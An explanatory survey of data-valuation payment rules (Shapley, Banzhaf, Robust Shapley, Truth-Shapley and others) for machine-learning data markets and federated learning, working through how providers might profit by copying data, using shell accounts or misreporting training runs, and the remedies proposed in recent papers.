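Real data sets overlap only partly, and a new one usually adds less the more data a model already has. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) studied copying in all games with such diminishing returns. They assumed that a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already contains the original or another copy.

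If a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the same data, a provider who submits copies under several names earns something only when one of those names joins a coalition that has none of the others. Copying therefore changes the weights on the provider's contributions but not the contributions themselves. Suppose three providers have equally useful data, and a model gains 3 points of accuracy from one data set, 5 from two and 6 from all three. A provider adds 3 points if it joins first, 2 if it joins second and 1 if it joins third. The Shapley value gives each case a weight of 1/3, so the provider receives 2. If it makes one copy, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and its total rises to 2.33, because one of its two names is now more likely to join early, when data add the most accuracy.

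Han and colleagues proved that a provider's total Shapley value never falls as the provider adds copies, and that it approaches what the provider's data would earn alone, which is 3 in this example. The first copy brings the largest gain. Adding k copies multiplies the provider's total raw Banzhaf value by (k + 1)/2ᵏ, so one copy leaves it unchanged.

Their general condition covers every semivalue. Let Wₖ(p) be the total weight that a rule puts on a provider's average contributions to groups of at most p other providers, once the provider has made k copies. Copying never pays, in any game with diminishing returns, if and only if

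$$W_k(p)\le W_0(p)\qquad\text{for all } p \text{ and } k.$$

Copying must not increase the combined weight on small groups, whatever the cutoff for "small". Since a provider contributes most to small groups, a rule that fails this test at even one cutoff rewards copying in some game. The Shapley value fails because each copy increases the combined weight on the smallest groups.

Two other rules pass. Leave-one-out credits each provider with the accuracy the model would lose without its data, which is zero once a copy exists. Han and colleagues also constructed a "Robust Shapley value", which lowers the weight of each small coalition to the weight the Shapley value gives a middle-sized coalition. The table shows what the copying provider receives in the three-provider example.

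| Extra copies | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Robust Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |

Both rules pay out less than the model is worth even when everyone is honest. The three providers together receive 4.5 of the 6 points under the Robust Shapley value and 3 under leave-one-out. The raw Banzhaf value happens to pay exactly 6 here, but only 5.5 after one copy. Scaling the payments back up to 6 would give the copier 2.18, a small gain.

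A copier can disguise its copies by adding noise to them. Han and colleagues showed that if each altered copy adds at most ε to the value of a coalition that already has another version, the copier's total payoff from k copies is at most (k + 1)ε higher than it would be with exact copies.

They tested the rules by training neural networks on three public data sets: records of forest land and two collections of small photographs. In the tests for which they give sizes, three to five honest providers each held 1,000 or 2,000 examples. Another provider entered a growing number of copies. Contributions shrank as coalitions grew, and a copy added almost nothing once another was present, so both assumptions were reasonable. In every test, the copier's share of all payments rose under the Shapley value but not under the raw Banzhaf or Robust Shapley value. Leave-one-out gave erratic results because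 it depends on the small difference between two training runs, each of which involves chance.

These rules deter an owner from copying its own data, but they do not stop someone else from copying the data. Suppose one owner has the only copy of information worth 1, and so receives 1. If a newcomer obtains the data and enters them as its own, the owner and the newcomer each receive 1/2 under both the Shapley value and the raw Banzhaf value. The owner loses half its income, and the newcomer gains because it had nothing before.

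### A penalty for similar data

Another approach is to pay less for data that resemble other data on offer. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a market in which a buyer brings a prediction task and says how much an increase in accuracy is worth. A logistics company might want to forecast demand from counts of people passing various shops. The market trains a model on the data that the buyer's bid can cover, charges for the improvement in accuracy, and divides the revenue among the sellers.

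Agarwal and colleagues start from each seller's Shapley value and multiply it by a penalty. If φ is the Shapley value of seller m and SM measures the similarity of two data sets on a scale from 0 to 1, the seller receives

$$\varphi_m\,\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{j\neq m}\mathrm{SM}(X_m,X_j)\Bigr)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is the natural logarithm of 2, every exact copy on the market halves the payment for all the others.

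With the penalty, a seller never gains by copying its data. A copy cannot raise the original's Shapley value, because it adds nothing when the original is already present and makes the original redundant when the copy arrives first. A seller with k extra copies therefore has at most k + 1 times its old Shapley value. The penalty divides this by 2ᵏ, which is at least k + 1 for every whole number k.

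The drawback is that the market no longer pays out everything it collects. In the example with two owners of the same information, each has a Shapley value of 1/2 but receives 1/4, so half of the revenue is left over even though nobody has cheated. If one of them adds a copy, each of the three accounts receives 1/12. The copier's total drops from 1/4 to 1/6, the rival's payment drops to 1/12, and three quarters of the revenue is left over. A market that cannot distinguish accounts cannot avoid this, because splitting the full amount equally among identical accounts would give the copier 2/3 again.

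The penalty also reduces payments to sellers who have not copied anything, since neighbouring shops, for example, naturally have similar customers. A shop whose records have a similarity of 0.5 with those of each of ten other shops would receive 1/32 of its Shapley value. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, describe the penalty as a heuristic. They also point out that buyers in this market can resell the data they receive. In their own design, every participant both buys and sells, and nobody receives anyone else's data.

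### Shell companies

A provider can also divide its data among several accounts without copying anything. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack. It works against the group Shapley value, which treats each company's whole data set as one player. Markets have a practical reason to use this version, because a model may have millions of data points but only a few dozen suppliers.

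Whether dividing the data pays depends on the learning curve, which shows the expected accuracy of a model trained on s randomly chosen points. If U(s) is that accuracy, Lee and colleagues require that

$$U(s+3)-3\,U(s+2)+3\,U(s+1)-U(s)>0.$$

This holds when each extra point adds less than the one before and the decline gradually slows, as on a typical learning curve. Economists call the same property of a person's utility function prudence. Lee and colleagues proved that if the condition holds and all the points come from the same source, a company always expects to gain by splitting its data in two.

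The proof depends on how much the two halves overlap, meaning how much less they add together than the sum of what each would add alone. Splitting increases the company's total when few of the other companies are present and reduces it when most of them are. These gains and losses would cancel if the overlap were always the same. Under the condition, the halves overlap most when there is little other data, so the gains outweigh the losses.

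For example, suppose that companies A and B have 100 data points each and that s points give a model an accuracy gain of s/(s + 100). Each company adds 1/2 if it joins first and 1/6 if it joins second, so both receive the average, 0.333. The table shows what happens when B divides its points equally among several companies.

| Companies that B uses | A receives | B receives in total |
|---|---|---|
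| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.311 | 0.356 |
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.288 | 0.379 |

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with two groups of 100 data points each. They kept group A whole and split group B into more and more parts. A's group Shapley value fell, although the data stayed the same.

In another test, they further trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 pictures of each of four brands' logos. They had it generate each logo in turn and divided a royalty among the brands according to how much their pictures helped. They then split the Google pictures into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with the Sprite pictures. Both brands' royalties rose, and each received more than Vodafone even for pictures of the Vodafone logo.

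Their solution is to calculate a Shapley value for every data point and pay each company the sum for its points. This is the same idea as paying for skills instead of agents. Lee and colleagues proved that it is the only rule that meets five conditions. Four are versions of Shapley's own axioms for groups, and the fifth, faithfulness, requires that a group's payment not depend on how the other points are grouped. The proof has three steps:

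1. If every point is its own group, Shapley's axioms give each point its Shapley value.
2. If one company then combines its points into a group and all the others stay single, faithfulness means that the other points' payments do not change. The payments must still add up to the total, so the company receives exactly the sum of its points' Shapley values.
3. However the other points combine, faithfulness keeps the company's payment the same.

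In the example, this gives A and B 0.333 each, no matter how many companies B uses. In the logo test, the royalties stayed the same after the split. Calculating a value for every point takes a lot of computation, but Lee and colleagues found a way to estimate a company's total directly. If the company holds a fixed fraction of the n points, the number of models to train and test grows only slightly faster than n, whereas estimating every point separately to the accuracy needed makes it grow roughly as n².

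Paying by the point removes the gain from dividing a data set but not the gain from copying it. In the example with two owners of the same information, if each owner holds the information as a single point, each point has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one owner then copies its point, the three points are worth 1/3 each, and that owner receives 2/3, as before. Faithfulness does not prevent this, because it only compares different ways of grouping the same points, and a copy is a new point.

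Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing duplicates before calculating the values, but they call this remedy ad hoc. They leave open how to prevent copying in general without bringing back the gain from splitting.

### Paying for clusters of similar data

Burnat and Davidson turned the idea of removing duplicates into a complete payment rule. A program compares the data points and links those that look alike or that come from the same source according to records. Points connected by a chain of links form a cluster, and each cluster becomes one player.

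The organiser then has to prevent copies from influencing the model, because training on ten copies of an example gives it ten times the normal weight. Burnat and Davidson replace each cluster with a representative, for instance one copy of each distinct example, before measuring accuracy. They calculate the Shapley value, or another semivalue, for each cluster and divide it among the accounts with data in that cluster.

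The last step can reintroduce the original problem. In the example with two owners, all the copies fall into one cluster worth 1. If the organiser divides this equally among the accounts, an owner who opens another account raises its share from 1/2 to 2/3. Dividing by the number of distinct examples avoids this only if a fixed rule determines who owns an example that several accounts have submitted. The data alone cannot show who owns it, because one person with two accounts looks the same as two people who happen to have the same data.

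Burnat and Davidson proved that manipulation gains nothing if it leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and if the manipulator's accounts together keep the same share of each cluster. In other cases, provided that they can match some of the manipulator's clusters one to one with its honest ones, the gain is at most the sum of four terms:

- **Allocation leakage:** the extra share of a cluster's payment that the manipulator gets by having more accounts in it.
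- **Escaped clusters:** the value of clusters that the manipulator creates by altering copies enough for the program to miss the resemblance.
- **Drift:** the change in the value of the manipulator's remaining clusters.
- **Estimation error:** at most twice the number of clusters times the error in the estimate for each one.

A test of the method used artificial data with eight providers, each holding 60 examples. One provider either divided its data among three accounts or entered copies through a second account. The table gives its total payment after the manipulation as a multiple of its payment when honest, averaged over 50 runs.

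| Manipulation | Shapley value of accounts | Raw Banzhaf value of accounts | Shapley value of clusters, by similarity | Shapley value of clusters, owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing data among three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Copies with added noise | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering by similarity turned a 74 per cent gain from copying into a 4 per cent loss, as good a result as when the true owners were known. The raw Banzhaf value removed the gain without clustering. Burnat and Davidson also tried paying the same amount for every example. This had the same weakness as paying per data point, since dividing the data gained nothing but copying gained 77 per cent.

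Clustering by similarity did nothing against a provider who divided its data, because dividing leaves no trace in the data. If someone with 60 different examples puts 20 in each of three accounts, the examples in one account resemble those in another no more than they resemble another provider's. Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.99 to 0.85 raised the gain from dividing the data from 61 per cent to 84 per cent, because the program began to merge honest providers' data and the manipulator's extra accounts then took a larger share of the merged clusters. To detect this manipulation, the organiser needs evidence from outside the data, such as identity checks, licences or signs that one person controls several accounts.

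Errors in the clusters can do more harm than having no clusters. In another test, Burnat and Davidson deliberately introduced errors while accounts shared each cluster's payment equally. The gain from copying was 13 per cent when the program missed 40 per cent of the true links, and 146 per cent when it wrongly linked different providers 40 per cent of the time. At a wrong-link rate of 20 per cent, dividing payments by the number of distinct examples instead of the number of accounts cut the gain from 80 to 38 per cent.

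The method also worked on photographs and news articles, but only with the right clustering threshold. Four providers had 50 examples each, and one entered slightly altered copies. Without clustering, the copier gained 7 per cent on photographs and 72 per cent on articles. A threshold of 0.90 or higher removed the gain on photographs. On articles, a threshold of 0.90 or lower worked, but at 0.95 and above the copier gained 78 per cent.

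The difference comes from how the programs represent the two kinds of data. Each example becomes a list of numbers, which can be viewed as an arrow, and the similarity of two examples depends on the angle between their arrows. The arrows for photographs were about 28 times as long as those for articles, so the same amount of noise barely changed the direction of the photographs' arrows. A copied photograph kept a similarity of about 0.9998 with the original, but a copied article dropped to about 0.92 and went undetected under a strict threshold.

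Burnat and Davidson developed a way to choose the threshold in advance. The threshold has to be low enough to catch altered copies and high enough to keep chains of weak resemblances from joining all the providers into one cluster. They tested the method on a new collection of photographs, predicting that any threshold of 0.78 or higher would work. The copier received 1.70 times its honest payment at a threshold of 0.75 and 1.00 times at 0.80 and above. However, copying was not profitable on this collection even without clustering, so the test shows that the method can avoid a harmful threshold but not that it can stop a profitable attack. The predictions also assume that the amount of noise is known, but a real copier could choose the amount.

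Clustering can be combined with payment by the point. The organiser could merge copies into clusters, calculate a Shapley value for each cluster, and pay each provider the sum for its clusters. As long as every cluster belongs to one provider, merging would deal with copies and summing would deal with data divided among shell companies. But if most examples are unique, there are nearly as many clusters as examples, and calculating their values takes a lot of computation.

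### Records of who copied whom

Clustering treats the original and its copies alike. If the organiser knows which came first, it can give the credit to the original. The Shapley value averages over all orders of arrival, including those in which a copy arrives before the data it came from. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) leaves these orders out by adding groups of data in the order people produced them. In one experiment, two groups of exact copies joined a group of original data one after the other. Under ordinary Data Shapley, the original group's share fell to a half and then a third. When the originals came first, they kept their full share and the copies received nothing.

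*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows more complicated histories, such as data derived from several sources, some of which were derived from others. The organiser records which data came from which, and the rule averages only over arrival orders that respect this record. The organiser can also give each player a weight, and a player with a larger weight tends to arrive later, when there are more data for it to duplicate. With equal weights, every permitted order counts equally. The rule is budget-balanced and gives nothing to a player who adds nothing, but it drops Shapley's requirement of equal treatment.

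Leaving out impossible orders does not always remove the gain from copying. Suppose that A and B each have the same information independently, and A enters a copy that the record correctly shows as derived from A's data. The copy must follow A, so three orders are possible: A, copy, B; A, B, copy; and B, A, copy. The copy never arrives first, so it earns nothing, but its presence makes A more likely to come before B. A arrives first in two of the three orders and receives 2/3 instead of 1/2. If the organiser gives the copy a weight of w and the others a weight of 1, A receives (1 + w)/(1 + 2w), which is about 0.51 when w is 32. Making all copies wait until all originals have arrived, as in the experiment with groups, gives A and B exactly 1/2 each.

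Lee and colleagues tested their rule on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs. Eight providers each had 100 examples. One owned original data, another had rotated or blurred versions of it, and four used image generators to make new examples from those two sets. A copier took half its data from the owner and half from the provider of altered versions. A poisoner did the same but attached random labels. On the digits, ordinary Data Shapley gave the copier too much credit. Respecting the record alone turned the copier's value negative, since copies added late can make predictions slightly worse. Larger weights on the copier and poisoner lowered their payments further.

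This approach depends on a truthful record. If A hides that its second data set is a copy, all orders are possible again and A collects 2/3. A could do better by persuading the organiser that B had copied from A. With only those two data sets and that false record, A always arrives first and receives everything, even though B found the information independently.

Lee and colleagues describe the record as an input chosen by the user, not an observed fact. They argue that the result should depend on it, because when two people claim the same discovery, the reward each deserves depends on who copied whom. They suggest changing one entry at a time to find which entries need careful checking. They tried this on a model that predicts people's incomes, with facts such as age and occupation as the players. Most changes moved the results by less than 5 per cent, but a few moved them much more.

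Burnat and Davidson suggest using clusters where nobody can reliably say who copied whom, and priorities between clusters where the records are trustworthy. They have not tested this combination, and someone other than the providers would still need to verify the records.

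## Overstated data value in joint training, 2025 to 2026

The payment rules for copied data assume that the market holds the data and can train a model on any combination of them, which it can't do in federated learning. There, parties that may not share their records, such as hospitals or banks, train a joint model on their own computers. In each round, a central server sends the current model to these parties, called clients. Each client improves it with its own data and reports back, and the server merges the reports into the next version. Depending on the method, a client reports its whole retrained model, numerical summaries of its examples, or its predictions for a public set of examples.

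To pay clients by the Shapley value, the server also needs to know how accurate the model would be with only some of the data. It has to ask the clients to repeat the training for each combination of data, using only the data in that combination. The clients therefore help produce the figures that determine their own pay. A client told to use half of its data can use all of it, or deliberately spoil its contribution, and the server sees only the result.

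Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, described how clients can attack the measurement of contributions in federated learning by altering the models they send. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning*, studied data overvaluation, an attack on the repeat runs. It doesn't damage the joint model, because the server finishes training that model before the repeat runs begin.

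### Which runs to improve and which to spoil

Zheng and colleagues assume that each client's data come in blocks, such as bank customers grouped by occupation. The server values each block, and a client's value is the sum of its blocks' values. Suppose client A has blocks a1 and a2, client B has block b, and all three are equally useful. One block raises accuracy by 12 points, two by 18 and three by 21. Each block has a Shapley value of 7, so A receives 14 and B receives 7.

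A's total is also a weighted sum of the results of all the runs.

| Blocks in the run | Weight in A's total | Honest result | Result when A lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 alone | 1/6 | 12 | 18 |
| a2 alone | 1/6 | 12 | 18 |
| b alone | −1/3 | 12 | 12 |
| a1 and a2 | 1/3 | 18 | 18 |
| a1 and b | −1/6 | 18 | 12 |
| a2 and b | −1/6 | 18 | 12 |
| All three | 2/3 | 21 | 21 |

A's weight is positive when A holds a larger share of a run's blocks than of all blocks. A therefore uses both its blocks when the server asks for one of them alone, and trains on spoiled data when the server asks for one of them with b. A's total rises to 18 and B's falls to 3.

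Any rule that is linear in the worths of coalitions, such as leave-one-out or any semivalue, can be written as a weighted sum like this one, so a client only needs to know the signs of the weights to overstate its value. The next table shows the effect of the same lies under each rule. The last rule in the table, Truth-Shapley, is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose.

| Rule | A, honest | A, lying | B, when A is honest | B, when A lies |
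|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of blocks | 14 | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 13.5 | 13.5 | 6.75 | 0.75 |
| Truth-Shapley | 13.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The raw Banzhaf value protects A's total from manipulation because A has two blocks, and the score of any run that includes only one of them is added to that block's value and subtracted equally from the other's. The same cancellation makes the rule neutral to mergers of two players. But A can still lower B's value, which raises A's share if the server divides a fixed sum in proportion to the values. A client with three or more blocks can raise its own total by worsening runs that include fewer than half of its blocks and improving runs that include more than half but not all of them.

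### Attackers' gains in experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on seven tasks, two using tables of bank and rent data, three using images and two using text. Three clients held 8,000 training examples in 9 to 11 blocks, and one client, chosen at random, attacked. The researchers tried all three kinds of report and repeated each experiment 15 times. The attacker used all its data to improve a run and flipped the features of its examples to spoil one. Where the server could count the examples, the attacker shuffled its data into blocks of the expected sizes, so that each block resembled its whole data set.

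The table gives the average change in value over the 21 combinations of task and training method. Each percentage is a symmetric change, the difference between the two values divided by their average, so it cannot exceed 200. For example, a rise of 77 per cent takes a value from 1 to about 2.25.

| Rule | Attacker | Other clients together |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of blocks | +77% | −90% |
| Leave-one-out | +97% | 0 |
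| Beta-Shapley | +85% | −35% |
| Raw Banzhaf | +51% | −71% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0 | 0 |

Beta-Shapley is a semivalue that lets the designer give more weight to small or large coalitions. Zheng and colleagues used a version that favours small ones.

A server could try to stop the attack by not telling clients whose data are in each run. This would work in the example because A, when asked for a1, can't tell whether b is also in the run, and its weights for the two cases, 1/6 and −1/6, cancel. With more blocks the weights usually don't cancel, and the attacker can act on their average. Hiding the other blocks reduced the attacker's average gain under the Shapley value from 77 to 52 per cent but left it at 97 per cent under leave-one-out. Under the raw Banzhaf value the gain rose from 51 to 74 per cent, although the other clients' values then rose too.

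The attack leaves the joint model intact, but it can harm later models if the server uses the Shapley values to choose their training data. When the server kept only blocks with above-average values, the attack lowered the quality of the resulting model by 8 per cent on average, and by 34 to 39 per cent on one of the two text collections.

### How Truth-Shapley works

Zheng and colleagues looked for linear rules under which a client expects honest reporting to maximise its own value and minimise the other clients' total value, given its beliefs about what the others will report. They assume that when a run is supposed to use all of a client's data, the client believes it can't improve the expected result by using anything else.

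With this assumption, a rule passes the test if it meets two conditions:

- Runs that include only part of a client's data have no weight in that client's value or in the others' total. In such a run the client could always add its remaining data or spoil the data it uses, so any weight would reward one or the other.
- Runs that include all of a client's data never have a negative weight in its own value or a positive one in the others' total.

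The theorem as printed also requires zero weight on runs that include none of the client's data. This condition would rule out Truth-Shapley itself, and the argument holds without it because a client cannot influence a run it takes no part in.

If the rule is also budget-balanced, a client's value can depend only on runs that use whole data sets. In the example, these are the runs on b alone, on a1 and a2 together, and on all three blocks.

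Truth-Shapley first calculates the Shapley value with clients as the players. A adds 18 points if it joins first and 9 if it joins second, so it receives 13.5, and B receives 7.5. The rule then divides A's 13.5 between its blocks, a1 and a2, with a second Shapley calculation, in which a set of blocks is worth what A would receive if it owned only those blocks. With one block A would receive 9, so a1 and a2 get 6.75 each.

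Zheng and colleagues proved that this is the only budget-balanced, linear rule that meets Shapley's symmetry and dummy conditions separately for whole clients and for the blocks of one client. The rule does not guarantee equal treatment of blocks with different owners. In the example, b is interchangeable with a1 but receives 7.5 instead of 6.75.

When nobody attacked, choosing data by Truth-Shapley worked about as well as choosing by the Shapley value. When the server kept a set number of the best blocks, average model quality was 63.8 with Truth-Shapley and 63.7 with the Shapley value. When it kept the above-average blocks, the scores were 66.1 and 67.5. On handwritten digits, however, keeping the above-average blocks gave an accuracy of 64 to 68 per cent with Truth-Shapley for two of the three training methods, compared with 78 or 79 per cent with the Shapley value.

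### Where the remedy fails

The zeros for Truth-Shapley in the experiments follow from its formula. The simulated attacker lies only in runs that include part of its data, and the formula gives those runs no weight in the attacker's total. The experiments therefore don't test the assumption that clients believe they have nothing better to use than their own data.

Zheng and colleagues justify that assumption by arguing that a client with better data would have used it to train the joint model. But the assumption covers every run that calls for all of a client's data, including runs with few other clients. Some extra data might help B when it trains alone but harm the joint model, for example by giving too much weight to one kind of customer. B could sensibly leave this data out of the main training and use it later. If this raised B's result when training alone from 12 to 18, B's payment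 would rise from 7.5 to 10.5. The assumption also excludes clients who want to damage the joint model, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

The guarantee covers a client's total but not how the rule divides that total among the client's blocks. Suppose A uses both blocks whenever the server asks for a1, and spoils the runs with a2 so that they gain nothing from A's data. Truth-Shapley then credits all 13.5 to a1. The average for the three blocks is 7, so a server that keeps only above-average blocks now accepts a1. It would have rejected both of A's blocks if A had been honest.

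False names do more damage because the first stage of Truth-Shapley is the group Shapley value, which rewarded shell companies in the previous section. If A registers a1 and a2 as separate clients, each of the three clients has one block, and Truth-Shapley is the Shapley value of blocks. A's total rises from 13.5 to 14 even if both names are honest. A can also use the names to carry out the original attack, because every run now includes all the data of each name that takes part. The weights in the first table then apply again, and A receives 18.

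If a1 and a2 had separate owners, the owners could do almost as well by colluding. Without sharing any data, they could agree that each will spoil the run in which it trains with B alone. Each loses 1 point by spoiling its own run and gains 2 when the other spoils its run, so their joint total rises from 14 to 16.

Burnat and Davidson describe overvaluation and false names as complementary attacks, the first using false values under a fixed identity and the second using false identities. The known defences also conflict. Lee, Tang and colleagues proposed paying each company the sum of the Shapley values of its data points, which removes the gain from shell companies. But this rule gives weight to training runs that use only part of a company's data, so it rewards overvaluation. It is the only rule that meets the five conditions they set, so no rule can meet all five and also pass Zheng and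 colleagues' test. A server that pays by Truth-Shapley must therefore verify its clients' identities.

### Paying for data that the server can see

If clients can hand over their data, the server can run all the training itself, which makes overvaluation impossible, but clients can still submit false data. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, found a way to discourage this by changing how the server measures a coalition's worth. The server keeps a test set secret, and the parties agree on a Bayesian model, which predicts probabilities by updating a prior belief with data. The coalition's worth is the log probability that the model gives to the test set after learning from the coalition's data, minus the log probability it gives without any data.

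This measure penalises false confidence. Suppose the task is to predict a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and a party has seen two heads. Trained on these tosses, the model gives heads a probability of 3/4. If the party enters each toss five times, the probability rises to 11/12. The party still believes the probability is 3/4, so it expects a worth of 0.131 from honest data but only 0.007 from the copies, because the measure would now penalise tails much more heavily.

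A party's data doesn't affect the worth of coalitions that exclude it, and the party expects the worth of coalitions that include it to be highest if it is honest. Sim and colleagues proved that honesty is therefore a best reply under any semivalue, as long as each party believes that the others' data follow the agreed model. Their rule changes only the measure of worth, so it keeps the symmetry and dummy conditions.

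They tested it on tasks such as predicting heart disease and the output of a power plant. In the main tests, one of three parties tried five kinds of manipulation, including submitting only half its data, duplicating its data and adding noise to it. On average, that party got the highest Shapley value when it submitted its data honestly. But when they added enough noise to the test set, the party sometimes got a higher value by submitting noisy data or only part of its data, because this made the model less confident.

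The rule has other limits:

- The payments have no fixed total. If the server scales them to a budget after seeing the data, the proof fails, so it has to choose the scale in advance. It can cap each payment, but a party at the cap may be able to lie without losing anything.
- A server without a test set can use part of each party's data to test the others, but two parties with identical data may then receive different amounts.
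- Each party may submit only one data set, so Sim and colleagues also rely on identity checks.
- They leave federated learning to future work.

### Comparing two contributors

A broker may have no test set and no agreed prior. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a market in which buyers want to know the average of some quantity and contributors collect readings at a known cost per reading. A contributor could avoid this cost by inventing readings.

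Chen and colleagues proved that no useful mechanism can make honesty the best choice regardless of what the others do. If the other contributors collect nothing, one contributor can invent readings around any value, and the broker has nothing to compare them with. Honesty can still be a Nash equilibrium. The broker asks the cheapest contributor for all but one of the readings and the second cheapest for the last one. Prices and payments then depend partly on the gap between the two reported averages. If the two contributors' costs per reading are 1 and 3 and the buyers need 100 readings, the total cost is 102 instead of the minimum 100. The extra 2 equals the gap between the two costs per reading, and no mechanism can reliably earn contributors a larger profit in equilibrium.

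Suppose the readings have a variance of 1 and the broker deducts 9,801 times the squared gap from the cheaper contributor's payment. With n readings, the expected deduction is 9,801(1/n + 1). Adding the collection cost of n gives a total that is lowest at n = 99, so the contributor does best to collect exactly the 99 readings the broker asked for. A fixed payment of 9,900 offsets the average deduction. But the deduction varies widely because the comparison rests on a single reading. It would exceed 38,000 in about one case in twenty, for readings that cost 99 to collect, so the scheme would suit only contributors who don't mind risk.

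The mechanism also needs each contributor's cost. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (2025) shows that leave-one-out and Data Shapley give data owners no incentive to report their costs honestly, and adapts auction payment rules that give them one.

Collusion defeats the comparison. If both contributors agree to report zero, the gap between their reports is zero and neither has to collect any data. A single owner with two accounts can do the same.
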